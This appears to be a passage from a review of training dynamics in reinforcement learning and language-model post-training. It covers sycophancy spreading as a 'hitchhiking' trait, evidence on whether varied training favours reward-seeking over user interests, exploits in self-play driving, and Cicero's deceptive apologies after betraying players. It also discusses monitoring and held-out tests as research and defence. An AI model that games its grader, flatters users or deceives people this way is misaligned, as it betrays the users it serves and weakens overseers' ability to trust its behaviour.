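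A behaviour can spread even if it does nothing to earn reward, as long as it tends to occur alongside behaviour that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measure this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that can be read off a model's output, the change in its average level over one training update is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

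Here $s$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Flattery appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it appears in 40% of all answers. An update makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. Correct answers with flattery rise from 30% to 36% of the total, and wrong ones with flattery fall from 10% to 8%. Flattery now appears in 44% of all answers, although the reward never depended on it.

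Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a toy problem with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward was the same in every run, and a trait spread or faded depending on whether it was correlated with good answers. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned reward. The equation closely tracked the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

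The equation is an accounting identity and does not explain why a trait correlates with reward. That correlation may also change during an autocurriculum, because a habit associated with winning against one opponent may be associated with losing to the next.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework to explain why traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that.

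A simplified calculation shows how training in many environments can favour reward-seeking over habits that work in only one. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, and each one multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.02. A local habit starts with a weight of 1, and reward-seeking starts at one millionth. With one environment, both grow at the same rate, so the weight of reward-seeking stays a million times smaller. If the updates are split evenly among ten environments, each local habit is reinforced by 100 of them and grows to about 7, while reward-seeking is reinforced by all 1,000 and grows to about 400. The calculation assumes that both strategies work equally well and that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments.

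*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates, but with enough variety it can dominate even if it starts out very rare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because more situations reinforce it.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on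 the model or the training rather than follow from reinforcement learning in general.

Applying the framework to autocurricula is an inference. If opponents and task-setters keep producing new situations, they spread training over more environments, which should favour general strategies of every kind, including both the ability to drive in an unfamiliar city and any tendency to please the grader. The concern is most plausible for language models that write their own environments, which can reason about how a program will score them. It is less plausible for a small hide-and-seek network, which has no evident way to represent a grader. In a game with a clear result, seeking reward also mostly means trying to win.

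### When an adversary helps

The pressure that leads agents to find loopholes can also expose weaknesses in time to fix them. AlphaStar's exploiters exposed weaknesses in its league, and a language model playing Alice exposed them in a robot-control program. Gigaflow's reckless drivers served a similar purpose, since the policy had to learn to survive them.

However, adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. The Go programs learned to handle the attacks they had trained against without correcting the general weakness behind them. An adversary trained from scratch against the finished system is therefore a better test than the opponents the system trained with.

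Exploits are useful to researchers for the same reason. The swerve round the red light showed what was missing from the reward, and Sisask and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tested, an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

### Constraints, outside tests and monitoring

Simple repairs often fix the flaw they target, as the higher novelty threshold did in Pokémon, but after the StarCraft patch the agents moved on to another flaw. A constraint can also still allow a related unwanted behaviour. Messages from Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, generally had to match its plans. According to an expert player who helped develop it, the program also filtered out messages that would hurt its position, so it often sent nothing to a player it was about to betray. Afterwards it would sometimes apologise for not having seen that player's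 message in time, presumably because people had written such things in its training data.

Randomised reward weights give researchers more flexible control over behaviour. Lowering the weight on red lights makes Gigaflow's policy more likely to run them, with no retraining. Sisask and colleagues also checked that their weights affected behaviour. Pairs in which both drivers had a low weight on collisions made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. Changing the weights can only adjust behaviour that the reward already measures, so no setting would have closed the gap in the oncoming lane.

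Human behaviour can supply rules that are hard to write down. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way properly, and suggest adding human data for such cases. *SPACeR* rewards a self-play driver for staying close to a model of human driving, and reports results competitive with the best imitation-based policies. *TerraZero* criticises the burden of maintaining a separate reference model, and notes that imitation can keep self-play from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. That restriction may be worth accepting for a car that has to share the road with people.

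Held-out tests have the clearest record of finding problems. The red-light trick incurred no penalty under the training reward, and the researchers traced it only after an outside benchmark had counted the violations. But these tests can reveal only the behaviour they score. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not score it and rewards forward progress, so a policy with the same trick could have done well there.

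Monitoring during training could catch a change earlier. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unrewarded traits throughout, and their equation can estimate how much each update changes a trait from answers sampled before it. The calculation requires the updated model's probabilities, so it can reveal a change after one update but cannot prevent it. Someone also has to choose which traits to measure, which is easier for a known problem like flattery than for a skill no one has imagined. In hide-and-seek, the researchers had not expected anything new to emerge after ramp defence.
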